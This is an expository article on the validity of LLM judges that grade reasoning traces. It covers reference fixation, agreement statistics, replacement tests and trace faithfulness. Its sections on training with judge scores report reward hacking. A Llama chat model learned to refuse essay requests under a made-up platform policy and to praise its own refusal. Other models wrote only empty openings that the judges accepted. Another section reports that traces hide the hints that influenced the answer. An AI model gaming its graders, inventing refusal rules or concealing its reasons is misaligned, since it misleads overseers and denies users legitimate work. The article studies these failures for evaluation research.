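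A Lean proof is code in which every step must follow from definitions, axioms or results that Lean has already checked. A small, fixed program verifies this, and it rejects any proof with a gap, however persuasive the style. It accepts any valid proof, so neither a reference solution nor a grader is needed. In *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026), the company Axiom reports that its system solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam in Lean, eight of them within the exam time.

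People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one they wanted to prove. If a translation leaves out a condition or defines a term wrongly, Lean can verify a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Lean also gives no partial credit, so a proof with one missing lemma fails. Using Lean can also be expensive, and Dekoninck and colleagues mention systems that cost more than $50 per problem. According to Grayzel, most proofs will still need grading in ordinary language until formal tools cover much more of research mathematics.

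Lean also can't directly check a proof written in ordinary language. Someone, usually another model, first has to translate it, and may fill gaps along the way. LLM judges can fill gaps too. Naik and colleagues describe a judge that came to an incomplete argument, made up the missing justification and accepted the proof. Their prompt makes use of this tendency by telling the judge to repair the proof first, and then to reject it if the repair was more than trivial. A Lean translation needs the same check, because if the translator had to supply a missing idea, the theorem is true but the model's own proof was incomplete.

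## When do judges misread a trace, and can models exploit it?

A judge that fills a gap in a proof itself gives credit for reasoning the trace doesn't contain. Judges also reject correct reasoning because it differs from the reference. Both errors distort evaluations, and the damage can be worse when developers train a model on the judge's scores, because the model may learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly accepts.

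### Correct work that doesn't match the reference

A strict judge would give the eighteen-move solution to the reflection problem no coverage. Few studies measure how often judges reject correct work in this way, and the closest evidence comes from physics. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026), five models marked GPT-3.5's answers to 1,151 school and textbook questions, with and without the official solution. The judges were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1. Three people also marked the answers, using the official solutions.

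Without the solutions, all five judges gave full marks to 13 answers that human graders had given zero, and zero to 9 answers that the graders had given full marks. With the solutions, the first kind of disagreement fell to 2 answers, but the second rose to 12.

A change from 9 to 12 could be chance, but the average errors fit the same pattern. When the judges had the solutions, the error in their combined mark fell from 12.7% to 8.3% of the available marks. On the 652 answers that deserved full marks, it rose from 7.9% to 8.4%. All of the improvement therefore came from the other answers, where the error must have fallen from about 19% to about 8%.

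A reference solution helps a judge catch a wrong answer because the answer conflicts with it. It helps less when the judge rejects a correct answer for its form. One rejected answer gave the exact length, 9.361 yards, where the textbook had rounded it to 9.4. Others were reasonable estimates, such as how many books fit in a library, or sound explanations in unexpected words.

The judges had instructions to credit an alternative method if it was clearly correct, but also to be strict, and they had to give a mark without writing out any reasoning. Most questions were worth only one or two marks, so the study provides more evidence about rounding and wording than about long solutions that use another method.

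Yeadon and colleagues also gave the judges corrupted reference solutions, for example with the main number doubled. The error in the combined mark rose to 31.6%, and GPT-5.2 was among the worst affected. So recent judges can still follow a wrong reference and mark correct physics as wrong.

In *Curse of Knowledge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) use "solution fixation" to mean penalising valid solutions that depart from the reference, but their test on olympiad mathematics measures how often judges miss errors in solutions that resemble it. They took faulty solutions in which a judge had found the error, altered them to resemble the reference's approach, and counted how often the judge then failed to find it. QwQ-32B failed in 47% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 36%, compared with 11% and 8% for unaltered solutions. So a judge that relies on the reference can also accept faulty solutions. Some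 of the alterations may have moved or repaired the error, in which case the judge wasn't at fault.

### Three remedies and their costs

An evaluator can give the judge several references. *RefGrader* groups the known solutions to a problem by approach, picks the group closest to the proof being graded, turns that group's main ideas into a 7-point rubric and grades the proof with it. The table gives Gemini 2.5 Pro's average error in points on two sets of proofs. The last row shows the error from giving every proof the average human grade.

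| Method | MathArena proofs | IMO shortlist proofs |
|---|---|---|
| No reference | 2.32 | 1.76 |
| Matched reference, no rubric | 2.27 | 1.58 |
| Matched reference and rubric | 1.26 to 1.50 | 1.19 to 1.36 |
| Same grade for every proof | 1.87 | 1.68 |

On the MathArena proofs, a judge given only a matched reference still did worse than a constant guess, and most of the improvement came with the rubric. The rubric mainly helped with incomplete proofs, because a judge that can't finish an approach itself has trouble telling how far the proof has got.

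This remedy requires a collection of solutions, and a proof that uses an unrecorded method still matches no group. It also takes five model calls instead of one, though three of them prepare the references and rubric and need to run only once per problem.

Another remedy is a rubric that doesn't depend on the method, like the one Mang and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to write. But general criteria leave more for the judge to work out, and some evaluators prefer a specific scheme. For example, Dekoninck and colleagues' prompt for writing marking schemes allows an alternative approach only if the official solution mentions it. A compromise is to award points for proving a particular intermediate statement, or an equivalent one, by any method. The version of *RefGrader* that did this had the lowest error on the MathArena proofs, at 1.26.

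The easiest remedy is to tell the judge to accept equivalent steps, as the flexible instructions from Ma and colleagues do. Those instructions allow credit only for claims that the proof justifies, not for claims it only asserts. This approach needs no extra references, but the judge has to recognise which steps are equivalent, and a lenient judge may accept steps that are not.

### Ideas that a trace raises and then drops

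Long traces often contain ideas that the model tries and rejects. When judging a medical trace, GPT-4o-mini gave credit for one of these rejected ideas. A judge is more likely to make this mistake if it is prompted only to check whether a point "appears".

Developers can make a reasoning model cheaper to run by setting many of its weights to zero. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, October 2026) found that such models often reach the right answer but keep reasoning until they hit the length limit. With 60% of the weights removed, about 40% of the unfinished traces from two models contained the right answer, which typically appeared about an eighth of the way through.

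To count these traces, the researchers had to separate reaching an answer from mentioning it. If the right answer is 12, a trace might contain that number because the question mentions 12 people, because an intermediate step was 3 × 4, or because the model tried 12 and dropped it.

They used a text rule that looks for the right answer in a box, after "the answer is", or in a sentence with a phrase such as "so we get". To check the rule, they gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the problem, the right answer and the trace, and asked whether the trace states that answer "AS ITS OWN RESULT". The prompt excludes numbers copied from the question, intermediate steps, coincidental matches and candidate answers the model later rejects. They also told the judge not to solve the problem or give credit for reasoning that was only heading towards the answer. The judge has to supply a short quotation so that a person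 can check the verdict quickly.

The judge and the text rule agreed on 96.0% of 250 traces, with a kappa of 0.90. No person labelled the traces, so this doesn't measure agreement with experts. It also doesn't show that the judge can recognise abandoned answers, because the text rule doesn't check for them. The two could agree because few traces contained correct answers that the model later abandoned.

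The wording doesn't make clear whether to count a trace that gives the correct answer, 12, but later changes it to 10 because of a supposed mistake. Counting it makes sense for Nguyen and colleagues, who wanted to know whether the model had ever reached the right answer. It usually wouldn't make sense for a coverage score, so a judge of key points also needs to check that the trace asserts each point and doesn't later withdraw it.

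### Credit for how a response looks

The 13 physics answers that all five judges wrongly accepted had a plausible form but the wrong number. In one, GPT-3.5 calculated the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool as about 4.2 million newtons, which included the force from the water but not the much larger force from the air above it. When the judges could see the official answer of 28 million newtons, not all of them accepted GPT-3.5's answer.

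A response can mislead a judge that has a reference by imitating the reference's style. Li and colleagues also altered faulty olympiad solutions to match the reference's format. GPT-4o-mini then missed 55% of the errors it had found before, compared with 8% for unaltered solutions. They think judges overvalue phrases such as "therefore" and "let x be". They conclude that reasoning models are more vulnerable to biases of this kind, but in this test QwQ-32B (27%) and DeepSeek-R1 (32%) did better than GPT-4o-mini.

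Some judges will accept a response with no content. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave judges a question, a reference answer and a response, and asked whether the response matched the reference. Each response was one of ten near-empty texts. Four were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and the other six were openings such as "Thought process:" or the word "Solution" in four languages. The questions came from five collections, ranging from grade-school arithmetic to competition mathematics and general knowledge.

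Every "yes" is a false positive. The table gives the average false positive rate over all texts and collections, and the highest rate for any one text on any one collection. The last column shows how well the judge agreed with people on 500 ordinary responses, where the study reports this.

| Judge | Average false positives | Worst case | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
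| Qwen 2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | – |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | – |
| Master-RM-7B (repaired) | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Qwen 2.5 72B agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did on ordinary responses, but it accepted two thirds of the near-empty ones. The smaller Qwen 2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, agreed well with people and had fairly low false-positive rates, while those with 32 and 72 billion accepted more of the near-empty responses.

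Removing the question from the prompt helped a great deal in mathematics, cutting Qwen 2.5 72B's rate on grade-school problems from 87.6% to zero. This may be because the judge had been solving the problem itself and comparing its own answer with the reference. The rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on one set of general reasoning questions, where a judge often needs the question to understand the answer. Having the judge reason first and taking a majority vote over five runs was unreliable. It lowered the larger model's average rate to 50.9% but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

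To repair this weakness, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each solution, and labelled it as a non-match. They added these examples to 160,000 ordinary ones and trained Qwen 2.5 7B on the whole set to make Master-RM-7B. None of the ten test texts was in the added data.

However, most of the improvement came from the ordinary examples. A judge trained from the same starting model on those alone had an average rate of 1.1%. The added sentences mattered more for the worst case, which fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. The repair covers only empty openings, so the judge might still accept a longer response with convincing style and no substance.

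Nobody appears to have published the same test on the strongest judges of late 2026. Among the judges in the table, o1 did better than GPT-4o, but the newer Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space on 57.7% of one set of mathematics problems. A simple program that rejects any response without an answer would stop these particular texts, whatever the judge.

### What happens when a model trains on the judge's scores?

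In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to a prompt, a judge scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the judge has a weakness, the model may learn to exploit it. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises but the quality it should measure does not.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues treated gpt-oss-120b as the "gold-standard" judge and used its scores from 0 to 9 to train smaller Qwen3 judges. Some gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. The researchers then trained three small chat models on each judge's scores and had the gold-standard judge grade the results.

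Every chat model trained with a non-reasoning judge eventually exploited it. The model's score from the training judge rose towards the maximum, while its score from the gold-standard judge fell. A larger training judge delayed this but didn't prevent it.

Both scores rose with the reasoning judges, but when the researchers read the responses, they found that a chat model based on Llama 3.1 8B had learned to refuse requests. When asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, it replied that platform policy forbade writing text. It then added a marker that seemed to end the response, praised its own refusal and made up a policy against that request. It followed this pattern consistently in more than 100 responses that the researchers inspected.

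Warning the gold-standard judge about the trick in its prompt didn't help. The trick also worked on a judge not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the Llama model's responses to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which put the small model above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. It did much worse on the benchmark's hard prompts (39.1%), and the other two chat models didn't reach the same level.

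A second version, trained with a judge that compared pairs of responses, scored about as well as o3 on both parts. It made up extra requirements and then met them, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's requirements.

The reasoning judges had learned from the gold-standard judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. Chat models trained on reasoning judges without this preparation learned to fool those judges but got low scores from the gold-standard judge. Perhaps the small judges had picked up the gold-standard judge's blind spots along with its reasoning, so a model trained to fool them could fool the gold-standard judge too.

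Agreement with the gold-standard judge poorly predicted which training judges the models would hack. The best non-reasoning judge had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.90 with the gold-standard judge, slightly higher than the 0.86 of the reasoning judge that trained the Llama model. The chat models still hacked that non-reasoning judge, even though it had a rubric for each request.

These judges graded general preferences without expert references, so they had no reference to check a refusal against. gpt-oss-120b wrote the rubrics from only the request and the general grading rules. The study therefore leaves open whether models can exploit a judge that compares their reasoning with an expert's.

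Models can exploit a judge that compares answers. Zhao and colleagues discovered this when one of their training runs collapsed. The judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, had the reference answer to every question. The model being trained had stopped solving problems and wrote only openings such as "Solution", in fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words), because the judge kept accepting them.

Rubrics don't rule out exploitation either. Xie and colleagues found that a model trained on rubric scores for whole responses got stuck rechecking its own steps in 48.1% of responses, compared with 26.5% for a model rewarded for individual steps.

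*QED-Nano* reports a more encouraging case, in which a model's scores on two separate proof benchmarks rose along with its reward during training. The model has 4 billion parameters and was trained to write olympiad proofs, with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. For each problem, the judge used a 7-point marking scheme by Gemini 3 Pro that lists the results a proof must reach and the claims that earn no points.

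Proof benchmarks also need a grader, so results on a short-answer test are useful supporting evidence. The final model scored 68% on IMO-AnswerBench, far better than other models of its size. It gained some of that ability by imitating a much larger model's proofs before reinforcement learning began.

The marking schemes may have protected the judge, since a refusal or an empty opening would reach none of the required results. But the judge also reasoned before grading, and it graded proofs instead of chat, so comparing this with the March study can't show which difference mattered. A scheme could also encourage subtler hacking. If the judge gives too many points to proofs that follow the scheme's structure around a false central claim, a model trained on its scores might learn to write such proofs, and this would look like progress on a benchmark whose grader has the same weakness. Experts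 could test for this by grading proofs from before and after training without knowing which were which.

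## What does a high agreement figure prove?

An evaluator who reports that a judge agrees with experts could mean either that the judge applies the reference as an expert would, or that matching the reference is a fair test of reasoning. Most agreement figures are good evidence for the first claim but much weaker evidence for the second.

For example, the eighteen-move solution to the reflection problem is correct, but two mathematicians and a judge could all agree that it contains none of the three key points.

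### What if the experts use the same reference?

*When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (June 2026) describes a benchmark in which AI agents collect several related facts from a website, such as the submission deadline for each part of a conference. GPT-4.1-mini compares each agent's final answer with a reference answer. Human annotators graded 50 of these answers and agreed with the judge on 48 (96%, kappa 0.83). The annotators used the same reference answers as the judge.

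This audit shows that GPT-4.1-mini can compare an answer with a reference about as a person would, but not that the references are right. If a conference had moved a deadline after someone wrote the reference, the annotators and the judge would both reject an agent that found the new date, and this would count as agreement in the audit.

The finance study, ProofBench and probably MedThink-Bench have the same limit.

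Researchers could test whether the reference is fair by comparing the coverage scores with grades from experts who haven't seen it. They could also have two experts write references independently and see how much each trace's score depends on which reference the judge receives. The choice of reference can matter, since o3's proof grades moved further from the experts' grades when Ma and colleagues gave it a new marking scheme.

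### How an agreement figure can mislead

A high agreement figure can greatly overstate how well a judge applies the reference, often because the labels are unbalanced. In *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026), AI agents searched codebases for functions and classes. A fixed rule checked whether every name, file path and number in an agent's answer appeared in something the agent had looked up. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged whether the agent's trace supported every claim in the answer. The rule and the judge agreed on 77.6% of the traces, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.09.

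The judge accepted 6.4% of the answers and the rule accepted 20.9%. Two raters who accepted answers randomly at those rates would agree 75.4% of the time (0.064 × 0.209 + 0.936 × 0.791), because both would reject most answers. A judge that rejected every answer would agree with the rule 79.1% of the time, more often than the real judge did.

Elkoussy and Perez conclude that an answer had to pass the rule for the judge to consider it supported, but that passing was not enough. Their figures don't fit this. They imply that the rule and the judge agreed in accepting only about 2.5% of the answers, and that the rule rejected about six in ten of the answers the judge accepted. Neither rater was human, but the same arithmetic applies when one of them is an expert.

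A generous definition of agreement has a similar effect. Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Reasoning Score*, had GPT-4o-mini score traces from 1 to 5 on four qualities, such as coherence and factual accuracy. Its scores were within one point of a human annotator's 78% of the time. Pathak and colleagues don't report how often the two gave identical scores, but they do report this for GPT-4o-mini and two other judge models. GPT-4o was within one point of GPT-4o-mini 82% of the time and gave the same score 50% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 75% and 41%.

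On a five-point scale, two raters who choose scores at random are within one point of each other 52% of the time. A judge that gives every trace a 4 is within one point whenever the annotator gives a 3, 4 or 5. The rank correlation of 0.73 between GPT-4o-mini and the annotators is better evidence, because a judge that always gave the same score couldn't achieve it. However, only one annotator scored each trace, so there is no figure for how well two people would have agreed.

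Researchers can also raise agreement by leaving out disputed items, as Jacovi and colleagues did with 18% of the traces in REVEAL. Suppose experts agree on 80 of 100 traces, and the judge matches them on 74 of those, or 92.5%. If it matches a randomly chosen expert on half of the other 20, its agreement on all 100 is 84%. Leaving out disputed traces can be reasonable, since they have no accepted verdict for the judge to match. But an evaluator who later uses the judge on new traces can't know which ones experts would dispute, so the lower figure is a better estimate of the agreement to expect.

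Agreement can be high because the question is easy. Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, report a kappa of 0.94 between Llama-3.3-70B and each of two people. The judge had to decide whether a trace tried to solve a mathematics problem or concluded that the problem was unsolvable, and was told to ignore whether the reasoning was correct. The result therefore doesn't show whether the same judge could find a wrong step.

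Those two people were also authors on the paper, and they labelled only 100 traces. Authors know what they meant by each label, including anything they forgot to put in the instructions. They will probably agree with each other (here with a kappa of 0.96), and with a judge whose prompt they wrote, more than outside experts would.

In a small sample, overall agreement can be high even when there is little evidence about the rarer label. In the web-agent audit, the annotators marked only 7 of the 50 answers as correct, and the judge accepted 6 of those 7. The 95% interval for the share of correct answers the judge accepts runs from about 49% to 97%. Most of the 96% overall agreement comes from answers that both the annotators and the judge rejected, so its apparent precision doesn't extend to correct answers.

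### Single traces or rankings of models?

A judge can rank models well while often misjudging single traces. In *Beyond Accuracy* (November 2026), agents plan experiments to find which of 20 possible mechanisms explains a chemical reaction. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 each scored the agents' traces from 0 to 2, and the researchers averaged the two scores. Two researchers with chemistry expertise independently scored 60 of the traces, six from each of ten models.

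The table gives the rank correlations for two skills. Predictive reasoning means predicting how the proposed experiment would turn out under each competing mechanism. Experiment design means choosing an experiment that can distinguish between the mechanisms.

| Comparison | Prediction: traces | Prediction: models | Design: traces | Design: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and expert 1 | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
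| Judge and expert 2 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

For predictive reasoning, the judge agreed with each expert on individual traces about as well as the experts agreed with each other. This comparison slightly favors the judge, because its score is the average of two models' scores and so contains less random error than one person's score. For experiment design, the experts agreed with each other on individual traces more than either agreed with the judge, although the intervals overlap.

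As with MedThink-Bench, correlations are higher for model averages than for individual traces mainly because averaging reduces random errors. If a judge's errors on different traces are independent and have standard deviation σ, the error in the average of n traces has standard deviation σ/√n. With six traces per model, that is 0.41σ, but averaging does not remove systematic errors.

The correlation also depends on which models are compared. These ten ranged from GPT-4o to Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a judge can separate weak models from strong ones more easily than it can order the best two. Ten models are also too few for a precise estimate, and the interval for the correlation of 0.86 runs from 0.46 to 0.99. For experiment design, the correlation of 0.60 between the experts has an interval from −0.26 to 0.91, so it is unclear whether they ranked the models alike at all.

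If a judge and experts agree closely on models' average scores, the judge can be used to compare models on similar tasks, provided that the differences aren't tiny. This agreement doesn't justify relying on the score of a single trace, for example to decide whether a doctor or student should see it. That requires high agreement on single traces, as does using scores to select training examples or reward a model. When agreement is measured as a correlation, neither figure shows whether the judge's scores are too high or too low overall. To report that a model covers 76% of the expert steps, an evaluator also needs to know the judge's average error. To report which steps are missing, the evaluator needs the judge to agree with experts on individual key points.

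### Could the judge replace an expert?

Whether a kappa of 0.7 is good enough depends partly on how well the experts agree with one another. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns this comparison into a statistical test of whether a judge can replace a human rater. The paper recommends using at least three human raters and 50 to 100 items.

The test leaves out one person at a time and treats the others as the standard. On each item, the judge and the person left out each get a score, which is the share of the remaining people whose label they match. Whoever has the higher score wins the item, and equal scores are a tie. The judge beats that person if the data show, with statistical significance, that

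ρ_judge > ρ_person − ε,

where ρ_judge is the share of items that the judge wins or ties, ρ_person is the share that the person wins or ties, and ε is an allowance for the judge's lower cost. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the people. Calderon and colleagues set ε to 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd-workers, so the allowance is largest for the people who cost the most.

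Suppose experts A, B and C and a judge each check 100 traces for a certain key point. All four agree on 80 traces. On the other 20, one of the four disagrees with the rest: the judge on 8, A on 6, B on 4 and C on 2.

When the test leaves out A, it compares how well A and the judge each match B and C. A wins the 8 traces where the judge is alone, because A matches both B and C and the judge matches neither. The judge wins the 6 traces where A is alone. The other 86 traces are ties. For example, where B is alone, A and the judge each match C but not B. The judge wins or ties 92 traces in total, and A wins or ties 94.

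| Expert left out | ρ_judge | ρ_person | p-value, ε = 0.2 | p-value, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.94 | below 0.001 | 0.018 |
| B | 0.92 | 0.96 | below 0.001 | 0.043 |
| C | 0.92 | 0.98 | below 0.001 | 0.10 |

The judge beats all three experts and passes with an allowance of 0.2, but it fails with an allowance of 0.1. Two of the p-values are below 0.05, but neither is low enough after the test corrects for three comparisons.

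The judge in this example disagrees with everyone else more often than any of the experts does. It passes at 0.2 because the test allows a cheap judge to be somewhat worse than the person it replaces. Calderon and colleagues also propose comparing judges by their average ρ_judge, which they describe as the probability that the judge is as good as or better than a randomly chosen person. Here it is 0.92, but most of that comes from ties on traces where everyone agreed, and the experts' own average is 0.96.

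Calderon and colleagues tried six models from 2024 on ten datasets. With the basic prompt, none passed the test on MT-Bench, even though GPT-4 is often cited as agreeing with people 85% of the time there. But GPT-4 was not one of the six models, and the small sample made the test harder to pass.

This test requires every person to label the same items, which is often impractical when experts are scarce. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and measures how far Krippendorff's alpha falls. By default, disagreement (1 − alpha) may grow by at most a tenth, so if the human labels alone have an alpha of 0.60, the alpha with the judge included may fall no lower than 0.56.

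Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%) with a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. They passed in 95 (47%) with at least one prompting method, but this is a more lenient measure because it gives each judge several chances to pass. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets by this measure. Neither study tested judges on checking a reasoning trace against an expert reference, so an evaluator would have to run the test on that task.

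### What if the experts disagree?

Both tests take the experts' shared view as the standard, which is harder to defend when the experts agree on little. The allowance in Omar and colleagues' test grows with human disagreement. In their simulations, a judge that labeled at random could pass when the human alpha was below 0.1. Such a pass means only that replacing a person makes little difference, because the human labels carried little information. Omar and colleagues recommend running the test only when the human alpha is at least 0.2.

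Experts can also disagree because they belong to different schools of thought. Omar and colleagues simulated a large and a small group of people, each with its own correct answers. A judge that followed the large group usually passed, while one that followed the small group rarely did when the large group dominated. Similarly, if most of the lawyers who grade the traces favour one reading of a statute, a judge that consistently applies the minority's reading could fail, even if that reading is legally defensible. Omar and colleagues suggest testing the judge within each group separately.

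Evaluators can find out why experts disagree by asking them to discuss the disputed traces. If the experts quickly settle most of them, the causes were probably slips or unclear instructions, and the settled labels make a better standard for the judge. If they can't, a majority vote hides a real difference of opinion, and reporting the judge's agreement with each expert separately, as *Beyond Accuracy* does, is more informative.

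### Why agreement is only part of validity

In measurement theory, reliability is the consistency of a measurement, and validity is how well the evidence supports the conclusions people draw from it. Two bathroom scales can agree perfectly while both read two kilograms too high. Likewise, agreement with experts shows that a judge measures reasoning only to the extent that the experts' verdicts measure it.

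Tests of whether an LLM judge can replace a human rater can't show that the experts themselves are right. Calderon and colleagues prove that, when the labels are categories such as yes and no, an ideal judge under their test always gives the experts' majority label, so it is wrong whenever most of the experts are. Omar and colleagues point out that a bias shared by people and the judge is a problem for every test that relies on human labels.

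Omar and colleagues could compare their test's results with the truth on one dataset, a set of small photographs with known contents. Nine combinations of model and prompting method were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. Researchers rarely know the truth about a reasoning trace with that certainty. The closest substitute is to plant errors, as Berman and colleagues did in programs and Ospanov and colleagues did in proofs, but this tests only for the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

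Raters can also agree on something other than what the researchers meant to measure. Xiros and colleagues describe their label as the *dominant* behaviour in a trace, but they prompt the judge for the solver's *final* position. A trace that consists mostly of calculations but concludes that the problem is unsolvable could get a different label under each definition. Xiros and colleagues based their own labels on the judge's prompt, so the kappa of 0.94 doesn't reveal the discrepancy.

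Stronger evidence of validity would show that scores are related to something outside the grading, such as the physicians' preferences in *MedGuideX*. In *Beyond Accuracy*, models with higher scores for predictive reasoning tended to identify the right chemical mechanism more often, with a correlation of 0.74 across the ten models.

But a follow-up experiment in *Beyond Accuracy* shows that the judge's score can rise without a clear gain in accuracy. The researchers explicitly told nine of the models to carry out the reasoning steps that the judge was scoring. The average score for predictive reasoning rose for all nine. Their accuracy changed by between −5.5 and +4.5 percentage points, and none of the changes was clearly different from zero. Following the instructions may have made the traces match the rubric better without making the experiments more informative. The chemistry experts had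 graded only traces written with the original prompt, so their agreement with the judge doesn't cover the new traces.

### Does the trace show how the model reached its answer?

Even if a judge applies a well-made reference perfectly, its judgments may show little about how the model reached its answer. Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects that process.

One way to test faithfulness is to add a hint to the question, such as a note pointing to one of the options. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful trace should mention it. Xiros and colleagues summarise two studies of this kind. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models rarely mentioned hints that had influenced them. In *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin trained simple classifiers, called probes, on a model's internal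 activity. Probes applied before the model began its trace predicted its use of a hint as well as an LLM that read the whole trace, and probes applied after the trace was complete did better than that LLM.

A model that follows a hint can still write out the standard solution, and a judge would give that trace full coverage.

The code-search experiment by Elkoussy and Perez points to a similar gap between traces and answers. With the default prompt, Qwen3.5-397B answered about half of the questions correctly, but none of its correct answers met the rule that every detail must have appeared in something the agent looked up. The rule is strict, since one unsupported detail fails the whole answer, but the model still seems to have often relied on what it remembered from training. Across the three models tested, the share of correct answers fell from 52% for the most popular code collections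 to 24% for the least popular, although the collections may also have differed in size and complexity.

Xiros and colleagues looked for information that is present in a model but missing from its output. They trained one probe to detect whether a mathematics problem was solvable and another to detect whether the trace treated it as solvable. One impossible problem involved licence plates with two different letters that must also be the same. Llama 3.1 8B worked through this problem as if it were solvable, although the solvability probe classified it as unsolvable.

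This is weaker evidence than the hint experiments, because a probe may detect information that the model never uses. When Xiros and colleagues shifted the internal activity of two Qwen models in the directions the probes had identified, the models recognised more of the unsolvable problems. The same change had no detectable effect on the answers of Llama 3.1 8B or a Gemma model.

An unfaithful trace can still be worth grading, because it is also an argument. Mathematicians accept a proof if every step follows, even if its author first guessed the theorem. Expert references are arguments too. A physician who writes down three steps to a diagnosis may have recognised the disease at once and worked out the reasons afterwards. Comparing a trace with a reference makes sense when people will use the argument itself, as with a proof, a legal opinion or an explanation for a clinician.

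A high coverage score doesn't show that the model will reason the same way about the next patient, or that it didn't remember the answer. Evaluators can test more directly whether the model relied on a stated reason by changing the question. If a trace gives low ferritin as the reason for diagnosing iron deficiency, they can replace it with a high value and see whether the diagnosis changes. If it doesn't, the ferritin level was probably not the model's reason, even though that step matched the expert's.
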